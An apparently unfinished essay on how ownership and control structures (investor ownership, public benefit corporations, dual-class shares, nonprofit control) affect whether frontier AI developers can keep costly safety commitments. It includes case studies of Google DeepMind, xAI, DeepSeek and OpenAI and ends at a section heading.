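# Which Ownership Forms Can Sustain Costly Safety Commitments at Frontier AI Developers

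## Who owns a company, and what that does to a safety promise

Frontier AI developers are the companies and public bodies that train AI models among the most capable in the world. They spend billions of dollars on computing power before a new model earns anything. Many have published promises to take steps if a model turns out to be dangerous, such as delaying its release, turning away certain customers, or paying for testing and security that a less careful rival would skip. A promise like this costs almost nothing to make, but keeping it may cost a great deal two years later, when a finished model is waiting and a competitor is already selling one. Somebody then has to decide whether to keep it.

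A company's ownership affects who decides whether to keep a safety promise and who can fire them. Frontier developers vary a good deal in how they are owned and controlled. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is publicly traded. A nonprofit controls OpenAI. Trustees with no stake in Anthropic's profits help choose its board. Older industries have had other kinds of owners. Customers own many rural American electricity suppliers, and the US government owned the plants that made its nuclear weapons. Economists and lawyers have a fairly settled explanation of why one group rather than another tends to own a given kind of firm, based on costs to the people who do business with it. That explanation is a useful starting point for thinking about safety, but it is incomplete because the people an AI accident would hurt may never have done business with the firm.

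### Owners and patrons

In *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann defines a firm's owners as those who hold both the right to control it and the right to its residual earnings, which are what remains after it pays fixed claims such as wages, rent, interest and suppliers' bills. This definition covers cooperatives and partnerships as well as companies owned by shareholders. If a bakery takes in $1 million and owes $900,000, the residual is $100,000. If it takes in only $850,000, the owner absorbs the $50,000 loss.

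Control here means formal control, usually a vote for the board of directors, so a shareholder who never votes is still an owner. People who control a firm but cannot keep what it earns have little financial reason to run it well, which is a reason to give control and the right to the surplus to the same people. Some firms still separate the two rights. A nonprofit has people in control but nobody entitled to the surplus, so on this definition it has no owner.

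Anyone who deals with a firm as an investor, lender, worker, supplier or customer is one of its patrons. Owners nearly always come from one group of patrons, though in principle an outsider could own a firm by borrowing all its capital and buying everything else on the market. An ordinary business corporation is therefore a cooperative of people who supply capital. It allots votes and profits in proportion to the money each put in, much as a grain cooperative might allot them in proportion to the grain each member delivers.

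### Why one group ends up in charge

A group of patrons can protect itself against a firm by contract or by owning it, and each has its price. Hansmann's rule is that ownership tends to go to the group *j* for which this total is smallest:

$$O_j + \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}$$

Here *O_j* is the cost of ownership when group *j* owns the firm, and *C_ij* is the cost of contracting with group *i* when group *j* owns it. The original formula sums over every group, including the owners. This version leaves the owners out, which assumes that people do not exploit themselves. Contracting costs have the subscript *j* because they may depend on who owns the firm. For example, dealing with a firm at arm's length may cost customers more under some owners, who have more reason to cheat them than others do.

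Market power is the simplest of the contracting costs. A wheat farmer with only one grain buyer nearby must take whatever price that buyer offers. Farmers responded by founding marketing cooperatives, which buy from their members and now handle a large fraction of basic crops in the United States.

Lock-in comes later in a relationship, once a patron has invested money or years that they cannot take elsewhere. A tenant who has settled into a building is vulnerable to the landlord's next rent increase, and one remedy is for the tenants to buy the building together. Banks that licensed the Visa card from its creator, Bank of America, faced a similar problem. They grew wary of depending on Bank of America's good behaviour, and the company eventually sold them the whole system.

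Customers may also own a company because they cannot judge the quality of what they buy. Early in the twentieth century, farmers could not tell what was in a bag of fertilizer, and investor-owned makers took advantage of that, so farmers set up supply cooperatives to make their own. Investor-owned firms won the business back only once buyers could check the contents, partly because of federal disclosure rules. The change in regulation thus helped change which form of ownership was most efficient. Hidden quality also explains much of investor ownership. Someone who lends a company money for twenty years cannot easily see whether the managers are gambling with it, and a vote on the board gives some protection.

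Owners also have to monitor their managers. Hardware store owners make good owners of a wholesaler because they buy from it every week and will notice if it is badly run, whereas a saver with forty shares in a conglomerate won't notice bad management there. But the ability to monitor seems to affect who owns a company less than one would expect. Employees should be excellent monitors of the firm they work in, yet they seldom own large firms.

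Collective decisions seem to matter more. The economics blog antidismal, summarizing Hansmann's 1996 book on ownership, gives the example of a broken lift in a four-storey building that the residents own together. If the people on the lower two floors never use the lift and outnumber those above, they will vote for the cheapest repair over the quickest, even if the delay hurts the upper floors more than the savings help the building. Owners with different interests make bad decisions and take a long time over them. This is apparently why a wheat cooperative sticks to wheat, and why firms with many owners almost always draw them from a single class of patron. Investors largely avoid this problem because nearly all of them want a higher return. But that agreement makes a safety promise harder to keep, because none of them has any other reason to vote for it.

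Textbooks tend to list risk-bearing first among the costs of ownership. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies loses little when one fails, whereas a worker who owns part of her employer can lose her job and her savings in the same week. Hansmann doubts that this explains much about who owns companies. Families own most of the farms that grow America's staple grain, although they have almost no diversification, face volatile prices and often depend on a single crop. Large investor-owned farming companies have never taken much of the market.

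The rule assumes that costly arrangements lose out over time. In *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, a survey of the field, Foss and Klein (2005) point out that economists usually assert this without demonstrating it. Frontier AI developers are also young, and their founders chose unusual legal forms partly out of conviction. The rule is more useful for identifying where the pressure comes from than for predicting where a particular company will be in five years.

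### A worked example

Take an invented software firm that needs a lot of capital. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Owners | Cost of ownership | Contracting with investors | Contracting with customers | Contracting with workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 10 | – | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Customers | 22 | 20 | – | 9 | 51 |
| Workers | 16 | 20 | 10 | – | 46 |

Customer ownership is expensive here because there are many customers and they want different things. Worker ownership is somewhat less expensive. Both are far more expensive than investor ownership because of the 20 in the third column, which reflects the high return people will want for putting up large sums without control.

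If the firm needed hardly any capital, contracting with investors would cost 3 instead of 20. Worker ownership would then be cheapest at 29, followed by investor ownership at 30 and customer ownership at 34. A law firm is in roughly this position, because its partners do similar work and need little more than offices and salaries for their juniors. A company that trains frontier models is about as far from this position as a private firm can get.

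### People outside the sum

Every number in that table is a cost to somebody who deals with the firm. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) describes the standard case of a cost that falls on outsiders. A factory can use a cheap process that pollutes more or an expensive one that pollutes less. Its owners collect all the extra profit from the cheap process but bear only a small part of the damage, which spreads across the surrounding community. Economists call this spillover an externality.

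An AI accident could work the same way on a larger scale. It could harm a hospital patient whose records criminals have locked with a model's help, or someone who catches a disease that a model helped a stranger make. Neither victim has to be a customer of the developer. Some victims might well be customers, but that hardly helps them, because customers bargain over the price and quality of a service.

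The earlier table leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the expected yearly harm is 40 if investors own the firm, 35 if customers do and 15 if workers do, since workers might hear of dangers first and have less to gain from ignoring them. Adding these figures to the earlier totals gives 70 for investors, 86 for customers and 61 for workers, so worker ownership is best for society as a whole. Investors will still end up with the firm, because their earlier total of 30 is lower than the workers' 46 and none of the three groups bears the harm to outsiders.

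In theory, the outsiders could pay the patrons to switch from investor to worker ownership. The switch would save the outsiders 25 and cost the patrons 16, so the outsiders could cover that cost and still come out 9 ahead. In practice, the outsiders are scattered, and most don't know that they are the ones at risk.

The harm figures are made up and could as easily be reversed. Workers who hold stock in their employer and believe in the product might push harder for a release than a cautious pension fund would, and customers may want the most powerful model at the lowest price. The example shows only that the group that can own a firm at the lowest cost won't necessarily run it most safely, so safety has to be assessed separately.

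Liability law is supposed to close this gap by making the firm pay for the harm it causes. If it did so perfectly, ownership would matter much less. But companies have limited liability, so victims can claim against the company's assets but not its shareholders'. Hansmann notes in a footnote that this rule is arguably inefficient when applied to accident victims, and that it survives because potential victims find it so hard to organize. For AI, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants legislators to settle in advance who is liable for misuse and for models that act against their developers' intentions, and to help an insurance market develop, so that the industry bears the costs.

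Limited liability can make a safety delay unprofitable for a company's owners even when its benefit to the public exceeds its cost. Suppose that delaying a model by three months costs its developer $500 million in profit and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay is worth $1 billion to the public. But the developer is worth $20 billion, so that is the most its owners can lose, even if every victim wins in court. The delay therefore reduces their expected losses by only $200 million, leaving them $300 million worse off. If it also earned the company $100 million of goodwill, they would still be down $200 million.

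### Costly promises and credible ones

A promise to make that delay is a costly safety commitment, meaning a promise to protect the public that lowers the developer's expected profit when it is kept, even after any gain in reputation. Much of what AI companies do for safety falls outside this definition. For example, stopping a chatbot from insulting people protects them but also sells subscriptions, so almost any owner will pay for it.

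A company gets the benefits of a safety promise early, in the form of trust, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation, but bears the cost of keeping it later. If the people who would then profit from breaking the promise also have the power to break it, outsiders have little reason to believe it when it is made. This is true even of a sincere promise, because circumstances and the people in charge change.

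The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, borrows a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. A commitment can be credible because the person who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or because that person will have no choice, like Ulysses tied to the mast. For a developer, the first kind would mean that safety would be profitable, because of liability or customers who insist on it. The second would mean that the company needs someone else's consent to go back on its word.

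The best-known study of the second kind, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), is about kings and their creditors. In 1604 and 1605 the English Crown raised £111,891 in loans, under threat and nominally for one year, and more than £20,000 was still outstanding in December 1609. North and Weingast ask why a ruler who expects to borrow again would treat lenders like this. They argue that concern for reputation restrains rulers, but fails to do so under two conditions. The first is access to a new and bigger source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend him more. The second is a threat to survival, because a king who may lose his throne in a war this year cares very little about his credit in ten years.

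After the revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements. Government borrowing then rose more than tenfold in nine years. England was fighting France for most of that time, so the increase reflects need as well as lenders' trust. Still, earlier kings had also been desperate for loans and had not been able to get them on acceptable terms.

An AI developer that believes falling behind its rivals would finish it is in the king's position, and its reputation will restrain it least when the promise matters most. Parliament was a good guardian because it represented wealth holders, who stood to lose if the Crown defaulted, but the public that an AI accident might harm has no equivalent seat in a company. Someone would have to hold a veto on the public's behalf, perhaps a foundation, a regulator, or mission trustees, who have votes or vetoes for a stated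 purpose and no share in the profits. Such people gain nothing when the company breaks its promise, but they may not lose much by letting it happen either.

Commitments are sometimes loosely called "costly" in two different senses. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer some loss if it backs down, and the prospect of that loss makes a promise believable. A costly safety commitment is expensive to keep, but that doesn't necessarily make it damaging to break. A developer that has built an expensive testing laboratory has given some evidence of good intentions, yet the money is gone whether or not the company heeds the laboratory's warnings. A published policy binds the company only to the extent that dropping it would be embarrassing.

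### Directors, benefit corporations and votes

Company law has three features that come up again and again in attempts to make safety promises stick.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. A Meta shareholder sued, arguing that the company's directors should also consider how its conduct affects stockholders' other investments. Most of Meta's public shareholders are big institutions that own a slice of nearly everything, so if Meta profits by damaging the rest of the economy, they lose on their other holdings. He argued that directors should therefore manage the company for investors of that kind. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors serve their own firm's stockholders as investors in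 that firm, although founders who want the broader duty can write it into a company's charter.

Delaware law does not oblige directors to maximize profit at the public's expense, as *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) explains. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' decisions if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a board may use that freedom to protect the wider economy. A board that holds back a dangerous model is therefore unlikely to lose in court, but its shareholders may vote it out.

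A public benefit corporation, or PBC, goes further. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. This requirement covers people missing from the table above, but the provisions for enforcing it are weak. Directors owe no duty to the affected people, and any informed and disinterested decision meets the requirement unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The company has to report on its public benefit only every two years, only to its stockholders, and against standards chosen by its own board.

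Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance public benefit against other interests, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares between them or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is a $2 billion stake, and listing the company would lower it to $2 million. Easier lawsuits might not help safety, since a stockholder could sue over too much public benefit as well as too little.

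Public benefit corporation (PBC) status has also become easier to drop. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form, it set special rules for certain charter amendments, including a right for objecting stockholders to have their shares appraised and bought out. It has since removed those rules. Unless a company's charter requires more, the board can propose dropping the public benefit and a majority of the voting stock can approve it. A PBC's directors are freer than other directors to keep a costly promise, but hardly anyone can force them to keep it.

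Share classes do more to determine who decides. A company can issue several kinds of stock with different votes and different claims on profit. In an OECD example, holders of 100 shares with ten votes each outvote holders of 900 shares with one vote each, controlling the company with 53 per cent of the votes and 10 per cent of the equity. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6 per cent of the equity and a firm majority of the votes when the shareholder's case reached the Delaware court. Adams and Ferreira's *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* reports that about 10 per cent of US companies going public in 2000 had unequal votes, compared with about 35 per cent in 2025, and that founder-led technology firms account for much of the rise.

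Giving a founder extra votes can make a safety promise easier to keep, but also easier to break. A founder with 13.6 per cent of the shares and a majority of the votes bears less than 14 cents of each dollar that a delay costs, and shareholders cannot remove him for it. Nobody can stop him from breaking the promise either. Some companies limit the arrangement with a sunset clause, which turns the extra votes into ordinary ones after a set number of years or when the founder leaves. Stock can also carry a vote on one subject, such as the choice of certain directors, with no right to profits. Several attempts to protect a company's mission through voting rights have used this kind of stock.

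### Five questions for any arrangement

A developer's legal label is a poor guide to whether it can keep an expensive promise. Two public benefit corporations (PBCs) can differ more from each other than either does from an ordinary company. Asking the same five questions about each developer is more useful.

1. Who supplied the capital, and what control did they get for it? Investors who put in billions usually want board seats, vetoes or a way to get their money back, and a developer that has to raise money again next year will listen to them whatever the charter provides.

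2. Who can replace the decision-makers? Directors can take a loss for the public's sake only as long as they keep their jobs, so the power to appoint and dismiss them often matters more than the duties they owe on paper.

3. What costly safety choice actually arose? Plenty of arrangements look sturdy because nothing has tested them. The choice has to be one where the careful option meant less profit, after allowing for reputation.

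4. Was the cost paid? Here it helps to look for a delay, a lost contract or money spent, and to check that the company would not have done the same for commercial reasons. Where the promise gave way, the interest is in who pressed for that and how.

5. Who can undo the arrangement? A veto is worth little if the people it restrains can abolish it by a vote of their own, as the Crown could before 1688 and as the majority stockholders of a PBC usually can now.

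## Google DeepMind and xAI: safety promises inside investor-owned companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for a reported $400 million to $650 million, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology and a promise that nobody would put it to military use. Google agreed to both. Facebook had also been negotiating for DeepMind, which gave the founders some bargaining power, more than they had at any later point.

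### DeepMind's bid for independence

In 2019 *1843*, *The Economist*'s sister magazine, reported from an unnamed source that an agreement signed around the time of the sale gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Google never published the agreement or the names of the board's members. Journalists' later accounts describe a single meeting, held in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company founded by Elon Musk, who was a member of the ethics board. By the end of that year Musk had helped to start a rival, OpenAI.

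An agreement between a company and its wholly owned subsidiary is also a weak safeguard, because the parent controls both sides and can usually change the terms on its own.

DeepMind's managers seem to have recognized this, because they spent the following years trying to change who owned the company. In 2017 they told staff that they wanted to become a "global interest company", a legal form that did not exist. Their proposals included a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

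Google ended the talks in late April 2021. According to press reports quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, it answered that independence made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion that year. The founders were asking Google to keep paying while giving up the control that protected its money. Hansmann's account predicts that an investor will refuse this or charge heavily for it, and that the problem is worst in firms that need a lot of capital.

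DeepMind got neither the spinout nor the new legal form. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review its work instead, so the reviewers answered to the owner that DeepMind's founders had wanted to restrain. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He probably has more say over Google's AI now than he would have had running a half-independent laboratory, but he has it as an employee.

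### The pledge on weapons

The promise about military use lasted longer, largely because Google's staff pushed for it. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse. The same month it published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

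This may be the best evidence that an investor-owned AI developer will give up revenue to keep a promise of this kind, though it is mixed. Google also admitted that it lacked government certifications that parts of the JEDI contract required, so it might not have won the contract anyway. The pressure came from engineers whom Google badly needed to keep. As long as enough of them cared, keeping the promise was arguably good business, so the promise was credible in the first of North's two senses but not the second.

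The pressure then weakened. By December 2022 Google was sharing another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with three competitors. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military customers, with no visible effect. In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden uses from its principles. Hassabis, who had asked for the ban in 2014, defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That July the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million.

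Even if Hassabis and Manyika are right about democracies, Google dropped its promise easily because its managers needed nobody else's consent. Only the risk of embarrassment held them back, and by 2025 that risk was small because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to American defence work a few months earlier.

### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI, and for about a year its charter committed it to a public purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. In April it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, with the purpose of making a "material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended its charter again and gave up that status.

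xAI did not announce the change. It went on describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in court, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, from November 2024 until at least May 2025. The news came out in August 2025, fifteen months after the fact. xAI had announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month that it dropped the status, though the two may be unconnected.

It is hard to say how much the public lost when xAI gave up its benefit status. That status gives outsiders no right to sue in either Nevada or Delaware. But according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outside assessment every year and a published report, which is more than Delaware law requires. A company that found even this too burdensome, or not worth the trouble, was unlikely to feel bound by its public purpose when a great deal of money was at stake.

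In March 2025 xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX bought the combined company in an all-stock deal in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX published its IPO filing on 20 May and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, raising $75 billion at $135 a share, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026).

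xAI is therefore now one part of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. It is an expensive part. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives a net loss of $4.27 billion for the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $4.69 billion. It also mentions a contract under which Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. This could make a safety delay at xAI cheaper than it looks, because SpaceX could rent out the idle machines. The public would gain less from such a delay if a rival used them to train something just as dangerous.

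### Who holds the votes

SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reports that before the listing Musk held 12.3 per cent of Class A and 93.6 per cent of Class B. For those holdings to add up to 85.1 per cent of the votes, there must have been about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. If both classes have the same claim on profits, Musk owned about half of the equity.

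SpaceX discloses in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing for investors, that Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk will therefore choose that majority for as long as he has most of the Class B votes, even if his share of all the votes falls below half. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which the overseers of several investment funds point out that he can lose his job only if he votes for his own removal. Shareholders must take legal complaints to arbitration.

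Alphabet, Google's parent, has three classes of stock, with one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years together held a little over half of the votes with a small fraction of the equity. Outside shareholders therefore could not have dictated Google's decisions on DeepMind's independence in 2021 or on the weapons pledge.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share against one for publicly traded stock. This gives him roughly three-fifths of the votes with a small share of the equity. Meta's charter has no sunset clause to end the extra votes, and no public purpose. Public shareholders supply most of the equity, and bondholders have lent tens of billions more for data centres, but neither group can overrule him on whether to keep or change the company's AI safety policies.

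Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, supplied much of its early capital. He put in about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan raised in its first outside funding round in June 2026. A second round raised about 105.5 billion yuan from backers such as Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned China Mobile. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that none of these investors holds DeepSeek shares directly. They joined a partnership that owns about 17 per cent of the company, and they get no votes. A firm 99 per cent owned by Liang manages the partnership. The first round worked the same way, except that a state AI fund invested about 980 million yuan directly. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67 per cent, and he controls nearly all of the votes.

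These founders have different financial incentives to keep an expensive promise. Of each dollar of profit that a delay costs, Musk bears about 50 cents and Liang about 67, while Zuckerberg bears 14. Founders this rich may not care much about the next billion, so these shares are a poor guide to what any of them will do. But the usual argument for founder control is that a founder can accept losses other investors would reject. That argument is weakest when the founder owns most of the company, because most of the loss is then his own.

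Having the power to keep a promise also does not oblige anyone to use it. According to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026), Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek and was not working towards it. The company has since hired a chief financial officer and is preparing to list in Shanghai, which TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) expects early in 2027. There is nothing wrong with changing his mind about a listing, but he could change a safety rule just as easily, and so could Musk or Zuckerberg.

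Shareholders without effective votes can still put pressure on a company losing billions a quarter by selling their shares or refusing to buy the next issue. That pressure weakens once the company is in the big stock indexes, because funds that track an index have to hold whatever is in it. Tech Times reports that funds following MSCI's indexes, with $5.79 trillion in assets, had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days, although the research firm Morningstar valued it at less than half the offer price. Share structures that give outside investors little voting power are spreading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's filing to go public has five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale.

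### Five questions for DeepMind and xAI

xAI has faced fewer tests than Google. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. The final version took six. That was a cheap promise, and missing the date proves carelessness more than greed. A harder case came in January 2026, when users of its chatbot, Grok, were making sexualized images of real people, some of them apparently children. xAI first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. It blocked this kind of editing only after regulators in several countries had opened investigations and two governments had cut off access to Grok.

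Google's handling of its chatbot LaMDA also counts in its favour. It kept LaMDA from the general public for a year or more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. It announced a public chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Google's caution was real and lost it a lead, but much of that caution was ordinary brand protection.

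| Question | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the capital, and what control did they get? | Alphabet, mostly from advertising profits, in return for full ownership | Private investors at first, then SpaceX's shareholders, who have few votes |
| Who can replace the decision-makers? | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can elect | Musk |
| What costly choice arose? | Whether to sell to the Pentagon; whether to hold back a chatbot | Whether to limit Grok's image editing |
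| Did the company pay the cost? | Partly in 2018, no longer by 2025 | Only under pressure from governments |
| Who can undo the arrangement? | Google's managers, who dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 | Musk, under whom xAI gave up its benefit status in 2024 |

At both companies, whoever made the safety promise could also cancel it. The outside pressure that worked came from employees at one company and governments at the other, and neither group owned the company.

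### Bostrom's case for investor ownership

A defender of investor ownership can accept all of this and reply that governments should set safety rules while investors do what they are good at. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed case of this kind in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In his model, one or more corporations build AGI, people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them, and their home country's government sets the rules. He holds the view tentatively and wants people to compare it with the alternatives. Since the present system already roughly fits this model, the practical advice is mostly to improve it and to resist plans such as nationalization.

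Bostrom sketches an American version with a single listed firm, "AGI Corp". Foreign governments and their citizens may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country, and charities and other nonprofits hold a large stake. The US government can stop the company from releasing a product, or halt work on more advanced models until it meets safety standards. In exchange, the government promises not to nationalize the firm, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Putting data centres in several countries would make these promises harder to break, because a host government could seize the machines if the United States reneged.

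His main argument is that property rights and company law are old and widely understood, while a governing body invented for AGI would be untested when it came under the most strain. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the arrangement. A rival state that owned part of the leading company might feel less need to race against it. The model could also start soon, with existing companies.

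Bostrom compares this with a national project like the Manhattan Project, and with international bodies modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organization Intelsat. A purely American project would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at about 0.96 for a project shared equally among all Americans and nobody else, and at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. An international project might be fairer than either, but he expects it to be slow to set up and hard to secure, with staff from nearly 200 countries, and he doubts that the people now in power would agree to it.

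The model also supports a safety argument, which Bostrom only touches on when he remarks that AGI could affect shareholders in ways beyond profit. In the earlier example, the $500 million delay cost more than it saved owners whose only stake was in the $20 billion developer. Suppose instead that the same investors own most of the stock market, and that $40 billion of the accident's $100 billion damage would fall on their other companies. Those companies would recover about $8 billion from the bankrupt developer. The accident would then cost the investors $52 billion, so cutting its chance by one percentage point would save them $520 million, slightly more than the delay costs. An accident that mostly killed people and did little damage to companies would give them much less reason to delay.

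This only works if such investors have the votes, and at SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and DeepSeek they do not. Bostrom wants both profits and votes spread widely, but his own illustration would allow votes to be concentrated. It has shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes, the last kind for founders and other "key parties". If a company issued 900 million one-vote shares, 99 million ten-vote shares and 1 million 1,000-vote shares, the 1,000-vote shares would make up 0.1 per cent of all shares and carry about 35 per cent of the votes. His Gini figures are also based on who could hold shares, and they would be far worse if they measured influence over a company in which one man casts 85 per cent of the votes.

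Another objection is that shareholders vote according to their wealth, whereas an AI accident could hurt anyone. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks how much they would have under the realistic alternative. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. He also expects that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. They would have to buy stock first, which is easy for a sovereign wealth fund, but their suits may achieve little because courts defer to directors.

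The model demands the most from the host government. Bostrom acknowledges that when several companies compete, one that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to another. Some people conclude from this that only profit-seekers can stay at the frontier. A single company avoids the problem, but only because the government has helped it win with subsidies, antitrust relief and restrictions on its competitors. That government would then have to be willing to shut down a firm it had spent years building up, while foreign shareholders complained that a long shutdown amounted to expropriation.

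## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company that needed investors

Google and xAI could drop their promises because the people who made them also ran the companies. OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this by starting with a nonprofit, which has no owners. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set it up in December 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has the legal power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. But OpenAI has since raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, and the nonprofit has had to make concessions to get the money.

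### Why found a nonprofit

People who can't check what they are paying for have a reason to prefer a seller who can't pocket the savings from cheating them. Hansmann called this problem "contract failure" in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who pays for meals in a distant refugee camp, for example, will never see them. A relief company with shareholders could deliver half the meals and keep the rest of the money. A charity's managers may be lazy or incompetent, but the law forbids them to keep the money they save, so donors trust them more. Families choosing a nursing home are in a similar position, because a frail resident may not be able to report on the care.

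Donors who want AI to be safe for everyone fit this description well. They pay for work that benefits strangers, and neither they nor the strangers can see what happens inside the laboratory. The theory therefore predicts that a developer funded by donations will be a nonprofit, as OpenAI was. It predicts much less about a developer funded by subscriptions, because someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can judge whether it answers well and probably won't pay much more to protect strangers.

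The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned a similar idea into a model in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). A founder promises quality *q\**, and customers pay a price *P* in advance. The founder then chooses the actual quality *q*, which costs *c(q)* to provide. Each unit by which she falls short also costs her *b*, in guilt or in trouble with customers. If the firm is for-profit she keeps whatever money is left, so she ends up with *P − c(q) − b(q\* − q)*. In a nonprofit she can enjoy the surplus only indirectly, through a nicer office or a bigger staff, and each dollar of it is worth *d* to her, where *d* is less than one. She ends up with *d[P − c(q)] − b(q\* − q)*. Since she already has the customers' money, she improves quality only until

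$$c'(q) = b \ \text{(for-profit)} \qquad\qquad c'(q) = \frac{b}{d} \ \text{(nonprofit)}$$

where *c'(q)* is the cost of a little more quality. Because *b/d* is larger than *b*, the nonprofit founder goes further.

Suppose that *c(q)* is *q²/2*, *b* is 2, *d* is one half and the promised quality is 5. The for-profit founder stops at a quality of 2 and the nonprofit founder at 4. Customers foresee this, so if they would pay 30 for the full promised quality and deduct 6 for each missing unit, they pay the for-profit firm 12 and the nonprofit 24. The for-profit founder spends 2 on production and loses 6 for the three missing units, which leaves her with 4. The nonprofit spends 8 on production and has a surplus of 16, which is worth 8 to its founder. She loses 2 for the missing unit and ends up with 6. Even a selfish founder would choose the nonprofit here, because customers pay more to a firm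 that has less reason to cheat them.

The founder would instead choose a for-profit company if the product were worth more. If customers would pay 100 for full quality, she gets 74 from a for-profit and 41 from a nonprofit, because she loses more by giving up half of a large surplus than she gains from the higher price. She would also choose a for-profit if customers deducted nothing for missing quality because somebody else suffers from it. With a value of 30, she then gets 22 from a for-profit and 9 from a nonprofit. The model therefore predicts that a nonprofit will keep a safety promise better than a for-profit company with the same founder, but that the founder will be more tempted to convert as the product becomes more valuable. When the harm falls on outsiders, she would choose a nonprofit only out of conviction.

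Neither theory explains where a nonprofit would find billions of dollars. It cannot sell shares in its profits, so it has to rely on gifts, loans and its own surplus.

### From gifts to capped profits

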